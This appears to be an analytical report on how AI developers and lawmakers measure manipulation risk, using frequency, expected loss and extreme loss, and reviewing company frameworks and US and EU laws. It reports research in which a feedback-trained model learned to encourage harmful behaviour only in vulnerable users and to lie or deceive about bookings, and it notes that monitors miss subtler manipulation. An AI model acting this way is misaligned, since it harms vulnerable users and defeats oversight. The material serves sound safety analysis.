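Training can produce a model that manipulates only vulnerable people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn approval from simulated users. After each round of conversations, training made replies that got a thumbs up more likely and replies that got a thumbs down less likely.

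In one setting, the model played a therapist, and simulated users described temptations such as taking drugs. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but some rewarded encouragement to give in. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still learned to do this when the background information did not describe these users as gullible.

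Standard tests for flattery and toxic language missed the harmful behaviour. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the model scored about the same after training as before. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, which could make a developer more confident in a model that was barely safer.

The model needed a cue from the user before it misbehaved, so more test questions of the same kind wouldn't have helped. A random sample of conversations with the users it was trained on would have worked much better. By the rule of three, a sample of 150 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one person from a group that makes up 2% of users. Someone would still have to recognise the harm. Williams and colleagues found that language models acting as judges could spot open encouragement of drug use, but often missed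 subtler manipulation. In a flight-booking task, for example, filtering the training data stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

This is early evidence about what training can do, and it doesn't show that commercial chatbots target vulnerable people. The users were simulated, the researchers chose what those users would reward, and the largest model tested was small, at 27 billion parameters. The researchers argue that the simulation's exact realism matters less if even a few real users reward harmful replies.

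In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values. Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were below average when people appeared to regret having acted on Claude's advice, but people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly.

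Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training. For each of 360 invented prompts, they used it to select the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies. This changed the rate of harmful replies little. So real users seem to reward some of the behaviour that Williams and colleagues worried about, but this preference model did not strongly encourage it. A developer that trained directly on thumbs-up ratings would have more reason to worry.

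### Forecasts from the worst prompts

A small test can give some information about events too rare to appear in it. A prompt that produced a safe reply may still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a dangerous one, and a model that answers billions of prompts will receive many like it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast what will happen across many more prompts than were tested.

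They first estimate each test prompt's chance of producing the unwanted reply, either by generating many replies or by calculating the chance from the model's own word probabilities. They then take the ten riskiest prompts and fit a straight line to a transformed version of their probabilities. If pₙ is the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, the line is

ln(−ln pₙ) = c − k ln n

where c and k are constants that the researchers estimate. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

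Suppose that one test prompt in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful reply, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. If p is this minimum chance, −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which is the same as multiplying it by 0.75. If it is multiplied by 0.75 again each time the prompts become ten times rarer, the developer can forecast that one prompt in 10,000 will have at least a 0.56% chance and one in 100,000 at least a 2.1% chance, without having seen any prompt that risky.

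Low probabilities also add up over many prompts. If a model answers 500,000 prompts and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is more than 99%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk as well as the risk from the worst single prompt.

The researchers tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of the worst prompt among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the correct value 86% of the time. Across all the misuse tests of this kind, the method underestimated the worst prompt's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the lognormal distribution. Even with a margin as wide as a factor of ten, such a forecast is much more informative than finding no harmful responses to 900 prompts.

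The main weakness of the forecast is its assumption that future prompts, though more numerous, will resemble the test prompts. If a test includes nobody who has just lost a spouse and inherited a large pension, the method cannot predict how the model will treat such a person. The line also depends on only ten prompts, and the researchers checked it only for deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test. A popular chatbot would require a longer extrapolation.

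Jones and colleagues did not test manipulation, but a developer could use their approach to forecast how often a model would tell a user to send money to a stranger. The forecast would not estimate how much money users would lose as a result.

### Replaying real conversations

Test prompts can resemble real use much more closely if they come from real users. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI took recent conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, and removed identifying details. GPT-5.4 Thinking then wrote a new final reply to each conversation, and an automated system checked those replies for problems. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the new model's replies would comply with its harassment policy and about 1 in 2,100 wouldn't, before its other safeguards were applied.

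This is an estimate of a rate in ordinary use, unlike the results of OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests. OpenAI adds that models don't seem able to tell these replayed conversations from real ones, which is useful because a model that recognises a test might behave better than usual.

According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's paper on the method, replaying representative conversations largely leaves two problems, generating enough of them and recognising bad behaviour when it occurs. Computers can solve the first by generating more replies. The second affects the rule of three. If a checker catches only a share s of harmful replies, a clean result from n replies gives an upper bound of about

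3/(ns)

If a checker catches half of harmful replies, ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes 600,000 replies instead of 300,000. If it also wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 1,000, people will have about 600 false alarms to read. That is manageable, but harmful replies that the checker consistently misses are a bigger problem, because generating more replies won't reveal them. Such misses are likely to be common for manipulation, since people disagree about the harder cases.

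Replaying only the final reply also misses some manipulation. A model that spends 50 messages gaining someone's trust may write a last message that looks harmless on its own. In a replay, the earlier messages come from the old model, so the new one can't steer the conversation from the beginning. Because the user never sees the new reply, the method can estimate how often the model attempts manipulation, but not how often it succeeds or how much loss results.

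OpenAI acknowledges that how people use its models changes over time and that it can't fully recreate the original context of each conversation. In its earlier research, the method could predict whether a problem would become far more common, which is a low standard for a rare and serious harm. Outside researchers also have no access to these private conversations. OpenAI has tested WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share, as a substitute. It warns that people may have held back sensitive conversations and that older ones may not reflect how people use chatbots now.

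### Severity in 1.5 million conversations

Developers can also study real conversations with a model already in use. Sharma and colleagues, who did most of their work at Anthropic, analysed 1,499,397 conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three forms of what they call disempowerment potential. In reality distortion, a conversation could give the user false beliefs. In value judgment distortion, the user hands moral judgments over to Claude. In action distortion, Claude makes or carries out important personal decisions for the user.

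An automated system rated each form as absent, mild, moderate or severe. A mild case of reality distortion might be failing to correct a wrong statistic, while a severe one might be confirming someone's delusion about a government plot. The table gives the approximate rates Anthropic published.

| Form | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
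| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Action distortion is the most common form overall, occurring in about 3% of conversations, compared with about 2% for each of the others. But it is the least common form at the severe level, where reality distortion is more than four times as common as action distortion. Reporting only one rate for each form would have hidden this reversal.

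The overall rates also hide large differences between topics. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all conversations. A company could lower its overall rate by attracting more programmers, even if the rate for each topic stayed the same.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written. They found signs of reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720) and of action distortion in 0.018% (roughly 270). Some users had ended relationships or lost money. These rates are probably too low, since many people who regret following a chatbot's advice never go back to tell it.

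The researchers found no cases in which value judgment distortion had clearly occurred. By the rule of three, that would put the rate below about 1 in 500,000 conversations, but only if the system could detect such a case. They had no confirmed example to test it on, and they warn against treating the result as evidence that the harm doesn't happen.

The severe rates are uncertain too. A quick filter discarded most conversations, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining 110,233. It labeled about 1,140 of them (1%) as having severe reality distortion potential. If it had wrongly given that label to 1 in 200 of the conversations it rated, about half of the severe cases would be false alarms. Its ratings of 50 conversations matched one person's exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. That is reasonable agreement, but 50 conversations are far too few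 to rule out an error rate of 1 in 200. The count could also be too low, because the filter probably discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential.

Disempowerment overlaps with manipulation but isn't the same thing. Anthropic emphasises that users usually asked for these judgments and scripts, and Claude complied. Flattering someone's delusions might qualify as manipulation, but writing a break-up message on request usually wouldn't. The severity levels describe the conversation, not its consequences, so nobody can convert them into an expected loss. Because the researchers examined each conversation separately, they could not tell whether 1,000 severe conversations involved 1,000 people or 50 people who kept coming back.

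Measurements like these come too late for the people already harmed, but a developer can limit how many are harmed by releasing a model gradually. If a harm affects 1 in 100,000 users, a first release to 300,000 people has a 95% chance of producing at least one case. On average, three people would be harmed before the wider release, and the developer would learn of it only if someone noticed the harm and connected it with the model.

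## Which measure do laboratory thresholds and laws use?

Releasing a model gradually limits how many people it can harm, but the developer still has to decide how much harm would be too much. AI companies answer this in published safety frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have written their own answers. Hardly any of these texts name frequency, expected loss or tail loss. A phrase such as "severe scale" or "a single incident" usually determines which measure applies.

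### From an odds ratio to "severe scale"

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced its threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, and version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, keeps it. The threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", wording that Google also uses for weapons and cyberattacks. "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. Read literally, this is a threshold for expected loss, so a small chance of an enormous harm could count the same as a large chance of a moderate one. Google gives no figure for the threshold.

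Version 3.1 added a lower tier, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. Google has set these levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for models that might undermine human control, but not for manipulation. A model that could do significant but not severe harm by manipulating people therefore reaches no level. Google may add more of these levels later, and it relies on its ordinary safety practices for lesser risks.

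Google applied the threshold in its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind recruited 610 people in the UK for an experiment much like the later one by Akbulut and colleagues, with flip cards as the comparison. It calculated odds ratios for changes in belief and behaviour, then compared them with those for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and with an alert threshold. Both models changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures, and the difference between the models was not statistically significant. Google reported that the results did not come near the alert threshold, concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the main threshold, and judged the model acceptable for deployment.

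Google gives no figure for the alert threshold, so outsiders can't check how close the results came to it. The rise in the attempt rate since Gemini 2.5 Pro had little effect on the decision. Google relied mainly on the success rate because its threshold concerns people who misuse the model deliberately. It also had outside testers try about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy. The testers found a low rate of overtly harmful replies, which is another frequency measure.

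An odds ratio alone can't show whether expected harm is severe. Suppose N people encounter a manipulative request, a share p₀ of them would lose money without the model, a share p₁ lose money with it, and the average loss is L. Then

additional expected loss = N(p₁ − p₀)L

p₁ = Rp₀ / (1 − p₀ + Rp₀)

where R is the odds ratio. If 100 million people encounter the request and 0.01% would have lost money anyway, an odds ratio of 2 adds about 10,000 victims. If 10% would have lost money anyway, the same odds ratio adds about 8.2 million. At $100 each, the additional loss is $1 million in the first case and about $820 million in the second. Google would need estimates of N, p₀ and L to tell these cases apart, as well as some reason to think that an odds ratio from an experiment holds outside it.

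Google went further with other risks. For weapons, it estimated the harm in particular scenarios but warned that the estimates were highly uncertain. For cyberattacks, it studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years and asked experts what each stage had cost the attackers. For manipulation, it started from El-Sayed and colleagues' list of harms and had its own experts choose which high-risk subjects to test. Google describes this work as exploratory, and for now its threshold for expected harm depends in practice on a success rate and expert judgement.

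Newer models don't always get a new test. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's frontier safety page still pointed readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for full results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*, the safety summary for a model released that month, refers to an evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The framework allows Google to skip a new test when a new version is not materially more capable, which Google judges partly from general benchmarks. Relying on those benchmarks makes sense for weapons, where knowledge and reasoning matter most, but is riskier for manipulation, because training a model to be warmer or more agreeable could make it more manipulative without improving its scores in mathematics or coding.

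If a model reaches the manipulation threshold, Google considers a wider range of evidence before releasing it, including the effectiveness of safeguards, the scale of the release, and the "historical incidence and severity" of similar events. Both frequency and severity therefore affect the decision. Google also considers whether rival models are just as capable and less well protected, in which case it would probably judge the added risk of its own release to be low. If every developer reasoned this way, each could release a manipulative model because the others had, even if the total harm was severe.

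### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI used to test for persuasion before every major release. The first version of its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, December 2023) made persuasion one of four tracked risks and rated models low, medium, high or critical on each. OpenAI could not release a model rated high after safeguards. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes the critical level for persuasion. A model would reach that level by producing content that could "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief against their own interests. This threshold requires a success rate close to 100% but sets no minimum loss.

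OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, two months after it had rated GPT-4.5 a medium risk for persuasion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only risks of severe harm, by which it means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. To become a tracked category, a risk must also meet five criteria:

- There is a plausible way for it to cause severe harm.
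- Tests can measure the relevant ability.
- The harm would be severe by OpenAI's definition.
- The outcome was not possible with the tools available in 2021.
- People would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly undo it.

OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet its criteria but did not say which ones it failed. The size of the harm is an obvious candidate. The Consumer Federation of America used a rather crude multiplier to estimate that Americans lost a total of $148 billion to online scams and crime in 2025. A model that doubled those losses would add $148 billion, which is still short of hundreds of billions. At $50 a victim, causing $200 billion in losses would take 4 billion victims, about half the world's population.

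The last criterion also fits explosions better than scams. A romance scam builds over months, and many people could recognise it and stop paying before they lost everything. But a lost pension or election often cannot be recovered. Manipulation could therefore meet this criterion in its worst cases but not in most.

OpenAI also argued that many problems with AI persuasion need solutions from society as a whole, and mentioned its support for technical standards and state laws on labelling AI-generated content. It said it would deal with the rest through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. Labels could help against a deepfaked video call like the one that deceived Arup's employee, but they would do little for someone who already knows they are talking to a chatbot.

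Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that downgrading deception was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. He wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue with little regard for society. An AI safety researcher unconnected with OpenAI, who asked not to be named, thought the change was reasonable, arguing that the company could handle malicious persuasion through its terms of service and that the risk was hard to evaluate before release.

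Mowshowitz agreed that society needs to respond to many kinds of persuasion but argued that this was not enough, because no public awareness campaign would protect people from a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their interests. He also gave OpenAI's argument to o3, an OpenAI model. Its output described the argument as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category.

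The suggestion about a research category is hard to answer. OpenAI created research categories for abilities that might cause severe harm but that it could not yet track properly, and it moved nuclear and radiological risks into one. It left persuasion out of both the tracked and the research categories. The framework still covers some manipulation indirectly, because the long-range autonomy research category includes the ability to deceive people when a cyberattack requires it. But that category covers manipulation only as a step towards another harm, so talking a million people out of their savings would not count.

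OpenAI has a good case that ordinary scams are less serious than a pandemic and that its old tests were poor, but neither point justifies having no threshold for persuasion. A company could keep a very high threshold and admit that no current test can measure how close a model is to it.

### OpenAI's 2026 governance framework

OpenAI brought manipulation back in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet its legal obligations in California and Europe. The framework lists harmful manipulation beside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The other three risks each have a table with three tiers of ability and examples of each. Manipulation instead has a paragraph explaining that OpenAI's approach is exploratory and that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

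OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the three risks that have tiers, but is still at an early stage of working out how to assess manipulation. Its argument for monitoring is stronger than the one it made in 2025. An influence operation depends on fake accounts, repeated messages and an audience, and a test of the model leaves out most of these. As the Gemini experiments showed, tests with small stakes also can't reveal large losses.

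Monitoring has gaps, though, because a developer rarely sees what fraudsters do with a model's messages elsewhere. A company that relies on monitoring also needs to decide what result would make it restrict or withdraw a model. OpenAI sets no number of victims, total loss or worst case at which it would do so for manipulation. Its preference for monitoring is compatible with any of the three measures, and it has not chosen one.

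OpenAI also narrows the subject by defining harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. Scams aren't among them. If a model defrauded people entirely on its own, that might fall under loss of control instead, because OpenAI's category includes autonomous conduct that would be theft if a human did it.

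OpenAI is now revising the older framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the critical level for cybersecurity. Another unreleased model had already broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company considered the framework, which mostly dated from 2023, a poor fit for the systems it was now building.

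The planned changes concern security, alignment and the monitoring of models during training and internal use. OpenAI does not mention persuasion in the announcement and does not appear to have published the new version yet. Its new monitoring system looks for problems such as unauthorised access and data theft, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. Detecting a con carried out over weeks of friendly conversation would need a different kind of monitoring.

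### Scams, campaigns and warning lines

Other developers focus on different harms. Anthropic left persuasion out of the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its capability thresholds, because it thought the ability was not yet well enough understood. It now has thresholds for harmful manipulation and uses its simulated influence campaigns to help judge whether a model has reached one. This test favours reach, because a model does well by running many convincing accounts in front of a large audience. The ability to take one pensioner's entire savings would not improve its result.

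The February 2025 version of Meta's framework came closest to naming fraud as a catastrophe. One outcome Meta wanted to prevent was widespread economic damage to people or companies through large-scale, long-running scams. "Widespread" suggests the number of victims and "economic damage" suggests total loss, so Meta seems to have had aggregate harm in mind, but it set no minimum for either. The threshold depended on whether a model would uniquely enable such scams, meaning that criminals could not run them without it.

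OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly inspired its own five criteria. Meta also required a harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy, but still included scams. The two companies therefore reached opposite conclusions from similar criteria about whether fraud could be serious enough, which is awkward for OpenAI's position. It also means that the criteria leave a good deal to the judgement of whoever applies them.

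The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, uses two thresholds. A model that crosses a yellow line has shown early signs of a dangerous ability or tendency and needs stronger safeguards, while one that crosses a red line poses a risk the laboratory considers intolerable. In July 2025, the laboratory placed none of the models it had tested in the red zone for persuasion and manipulation, but it placed most of them in the yellow zone because they were effective at influencing people.

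That result is also based on success in changing minds and includes no estimate of the resulting harm. The laboratory's yellow rating and Google's finding that Gemini 3 Pro was well below its alert threshold may be consistent with the same view of how manipulative current models are, because the two warnings have different triggers. The laboratory's warning applies to models that are already persuasive, while Google's alert is meant to trigger when a model is close to causing severe harm.

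### Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers

The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, includes in its definition of harmful manipulation the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs in large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". Large populations are a matter of how many people a model affects. The mention of decision-makers is one of the few references to tail risk in any of these texts, because manipulating a single minister or general could cause enormous harm.

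OpenAI's summary of the risk includes the first idea but little of the second. Its examples all involve public opinion or democratic processes, so a model that privately manipulated one central banker would fit the Code's definition better than it fits OpenAI's examples.

Companies that sign the Code agree to estimate both the probability and the severity of each systemic risk. They can give these estimates in words, such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or as ranges of percentages and euros. Of all the rules, this comes closest to the insurer's approach of estimating frequency and severity separately. But ratings in words can't be added up, and two companies could mean very different things by "high impact".

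The Code also requires measurable tiers for the four risks it names, including manipulation, and lets signatories use other criteria only for other risks. OpenAI has signed the Code and presents its governance framework as the public summary of how it complies. That framework has no tiers for manipulation, so on a plain reading it does not meet the Code's requirement, although OpenAI could reply that nobody yet knows how to write a good one. Google has a tier for manipulation but has not published a figure for it, and Meta refused to sign the Code.

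The AI Act contains a separate ban on manipulation, in force since February 2025. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability or social or economic situation. Harm to one person can be enough, so the ban depends on how severe the harm is in an individual case, whereas the Code mainly addresses harm on a scale that could affect the whole EU.

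### More than $1 billion from a single incident

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, contains the most exact figures. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. OpenAI uses nearly the same figures in its governance framework but mentions deaths and not serious injuries.

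Insurers would call this one point on an occurrence curve, so smaller events don't count, even when added together. The threshold is high compared with recorded losses from AI fraud. Losses reported in the AI-related crime complaints that the FBI received in 2025 totaled $893 million, so a single scheme that caused all of them would not have qualified.

The incident must also happen in one of three ways: the model helps someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, escapes its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Manipulation isn't on the list, but the crimes include theft by false pretences, which is roughly what a con artist does, so a chatbot that ran a con by itself might qualify. If a criminal directed the chatbot's every move, the case probably wouldn't fall under this part of the law, however much the victims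 lost.

California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes political manipulation unless it leads to deaths, injuries or property loss. A model could therefore swing a national election without creating a catastrophic risk. The European Code would clearly treat this as harmful manipulation, so a developer that operates in both places still has to plan for it.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, applied to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage to money or property. The harm did not have to come from a single incident. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it into line with California's law. The amendments lowered the threshold for deaths and injuries but no longer allowed separate smaller losses to be added together.

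### Fifty dollars from 20 million people

Suppose a developer learns before release that its chatbot will talk 20 million people out of $50 each, for a total of exactly $1 billion. The loss threshold in California's law is more than $1 billion, so this total falls just short. One more victim would be enough to meet the threshold, but only if all the losses came from a single incident.

California's act does not define what counts as a single incident. Insurers have argued about similar wording for decades, because their contracts often limit what they pay for each "occurrence". After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center argued that the two plane strikes were two occurrences, which would have doubled the $3.5 billion limit. Juries found one occurrence under some of the insurers' policies and two under others.

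Many American courts decide how many incidents occurred by counting causes. If criminals plant one hidden instruction on the web and it makes the chatbot recommend a fake shop to everyone, the 20 million losses have a single cause and would probably be one incident. If the chatbot invents a different story for each victim over the course of a year, the number of incidents is much less clear. If the developer's decision to release the model counted as the common cause, every loss the model ever produced would belong to the same incident, and the word "single" would not exclude any of them.

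New York's courts have looked more closely at time and place when an insurance contract doesn't settle the matter. In 2007 the state's highest court treated asbestos claims against General Electric as separate occurrences, because people had been exposed at different sites and times. By that reasoning, 20 million conversations in 20 million homes might be 20 million incidents of $50. A court interpreting an AI law could decide differently, because that law is meant to prevent disasters, not to divide a bill between a company and its insurer.

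The wording also leaves a gap that a developer could use. If two unrelated flaws each cost people $600 million, neither exceeds the limit, although together they do more damage than a single flaw that costs $1.1 billion. Value at risk has the same defect when a company splits one product into several.

The table shows how the rules apply to this case and to a single theft of $25 million, about what Arup lost. The entries for the frameworks and the American laws hold if the developer could foresee the harm.

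| Rule | $50 from each of 20 million people | One theft of $25 million |
|---|---|---|
| Google's manipulation threshold | Unclear, since "severe" has no figure | Probably not |
| OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm | No, at most 0.5% of the amount | No |
| OpenAI's 2026 figure for a single incident | No, but one more victim could change that | No |
| Meta's 2025 framework | Probably, if long-running scams caused the losses | No |
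| EU Code of Practice | Probably, because of the large population | Only if the target was a high-stakes decision-maker, and perhaps not then |
| EU ban on manipulation | Possibly, if harm to a group can be added up | Probably, if the AI system caused the theft |
| California's law | No, but one more victim could change that | No |
| New York's act as first passed | Yes, if the model committed the crime by itself | No |

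The case would have met New York's original wording, which set the limit at "at least" $1 billion and had no single-incident rule. It falls one cent short of the limit in the current American rules. Whether the case counts therefore depends on a few words that have nothing to do with how manipulative the model is.

Google's answer depends on what its staff mean by "severe". A billion dollars is a large expected loss, but the framework also requires substantial changes in belief and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Spending $50 in a fake shop is not a high-stakes decision for most people, so Google could reasonably conclude that the model was below the threshold. It could also reason that a model able to deceive shoppers 20 million times could do something worse, and conclude that the model had reached the threshold.

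Consumer law has dealt with harm from many small losses for much longer. In a 1980 policy statement on unfair business practices, the FTC said that an injury can be substantial if it does a small harm to many people. The agency would not have to show that the losses came from one incident or exceeded $1 billion. But it usually acts after consumers have been harmed, and its rule doesn't specify when a developer should hold back a model.

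### One theft of $25 million

The $25 million theft is a disaster for the victim, but it is far too small to meet most of the thresholds. It is 2.5% of California's $1 billion limit, and it would take 8,000 such thefts to reach $200 billion, roughly the lowest figure that OpenAI's phrase "hundreds of billions" could mean. The theft also falls outside Meta's framework, which required widespread damage, because only one company lost money.

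A threshold based on what a model can do works slightly differently from one based on the harm in a single case. A model that could deceive one finance department into sending $25 million could presumably deceive others, so Google's threshold might apply because of everything the model could do, even though the first theft fell well short of severe harm. The developer would need to know whether the deception could be repeated or had depended on an unusually careless company, which would be hard to judge from one theft.

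The European rules could more easily cover a case like this. Under the AI Act's ban, $25 million is plainly a significant harm if the person or company that lost it counts as the victim. The Code's reference to high-stakes decision-makers might cover Shan Hanes, the Heartland bank chief executive who sent $47.1 million to fraudsters, since his decisions caused the bank to fail and wiped out its investors. But Heartland was a small lender, and the AI Act reserves the term "systemic risk" for harms that could spread widely through the EU's market or society. A similar deception at a major bank would fit that definition much better, even if only one person had talked to the model.

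Most of the American rules would not cover a series of such thefts either. Forty thefts of $25 million in a year would cost $1 billion, the same as taking $50 from each of 20 million people. If each theft deceived a different employee at a different company in a different way, California's law would most likely treat them as forty incidents, each far below its threshold.

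## How could a threshold use all three measures?

A regulator that wanted to catch both $50 losses by 20 million people and a single theft of $25 million would need a threshold that accounts for frequency, total loss and extreme losses. It could set a limit on expected loss, a separate limit for each band of severity, or a limit line on a graph of frequency against size. It could also use a two-part test, which a model fails if it harms very many people or harms a few very badly.

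The three hypothetical models from the discussion of insurance show how these designs differ. Per million conversations, model A costs 20,000 people $50 each, model B costs 1,000 people $2,000 each, and model C costs 10 people $150,000 each. The limits in this comparison are also invented, and a regulator could set them higher or lower.

### A limit on expected loss

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends basing misuse thresholds on expected harm. It divides a risk into scenarios, estimates the harm in each without AI, and then uses indicators such as benchmark scores to estimate how much harm AI adds. The method's six steps come from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a similar comparison to estimate how much AI increases the expected harm from cyberattacks.

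For manipulation, a developer could calculate

added expected loss = conversations × attempt rate × added success rate × mean loss

Suppose one in 1,000 replayed conversations contains an attempt to get money from the user. Suppose also that, in an experiment, such attempts raise the share of people who pay by five percentage points, and that the mean loss in bank records is $2,000. The estimated added loss per million conversations is then 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 × $2,000 = $100,000.

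The last three numbers are all uncertain. If each could be up to three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent and lognormal, the result could plausibly be anywhere from $15,000 to $670,000. With a limit of $500,000, the model passes on the central estimate but fails on the upper end of the range. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, say developers could test either the mean or the upper end of the range, and advise a larger sample when the range overlaps the threshold. Here, more participants would improve only the estimate of the success rate, not that of the mean loss, which comes from a different source.

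With a limit of $1.75 million per million conversations, B fails and the other two pass. C passes even though it ruins ten people, because an average doesn't show how the losses are distributed.

### A limit for each band of severity

Raman and colleagues also recommend graded scales of severity, with bands such as 0 to 10 deaths and 11 to 100 deaths, and suggest comparing the likelihood of harm with its severity. A version for financial losses might allow, per million conversations, 30,000 victims who lose less than $1,000, 500 who lose between $1,000 and $100,000, and five who lose more than $100,000. A would pass, while B and C would each exceed the limit for one band.

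The higher bands require far more data. By the rule of three, a developer could show that a model meets the lowest band's limit with 100 conversations in which nobody suffers a loss in that band. The same test would take 6,000 conversations for the middle band and 600,000 for the top band. Evidence on the top band would have to come from a gradual release, because researchers can't ethically cause losses that large in experiments.

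Raman and colleagues don't themselves apply bands to manipulation. One of the manipulation thresholds they propose concerns AI-assisted methods that outpace existing ones at stealing information or identities for successful fraud. This threshold compares methods, so a model could meet it whether its victims lost $50 or $50,000.

### Lines from industrial safety

Regulators of dangerous industries often set limits for accidents of several sizes. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) found in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that, at least for deaths, this is much more common than setting a limit on a single expected value. The limits appear on an F/N diagram, an exceedance curve that shows how often accidents kill N or more people.

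*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from the Health and Safety Executive, sets the best-known British limit: an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. Analysts usually extend this point into a line with a slope of −1 on logarithmic scales, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. The traditional Dutch guide value for sites with dangerous substances is 10⁻³/N² per year, where N is the number of deaths. This gives a slope of −2, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer.

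| Deaths | British line, per year | Dutch line, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

A slope of −1 gives every death the same weight whatever the size of the accident, because frequency multiplied by deaths is the same all along the line. The Dutch slope builds in an aversion to large accidents, in effect giving each death in an accident that kills 1,000 people a hundred times the weight of a death in one that kills ten.

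The height of the line varies even more than its slope. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly likelihood of 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. An AI regulator could therefore find precedents for very different limits.

For manipulation, a limit on the number of people who lose x dollars or more could take the form

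N(x) ≤ K / xᵃ

where K sets the height of the line and a its steepness. If a is zero, the limit is simply a maximum number of victims. If a is 1, and everyone a model harms loses the same amount, it is a limit on total loss. Higher values give more weight to the largest losses. Among the three models, A is the worst for any a below about 0.81, B for values between 0.81 and 1.07, and C for anything higher. The British slope would therefore pick out B and the Dutch slope C.

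Choosing the slope is a moral judgement, but the earlier formula for harm relative to wealth gives some guidance. It implies that losing 50% of one's wealth is about 13.5 times as bad as losing 5%, which corresponds to a slope of about 1.1. Losing 90% is about 24 times as bad as losing 9%, which corresponds to a slope of about 1.4. For losses to individuals, a line slightly steeper than the British one therefore looks easier to defend than the Dutch one.

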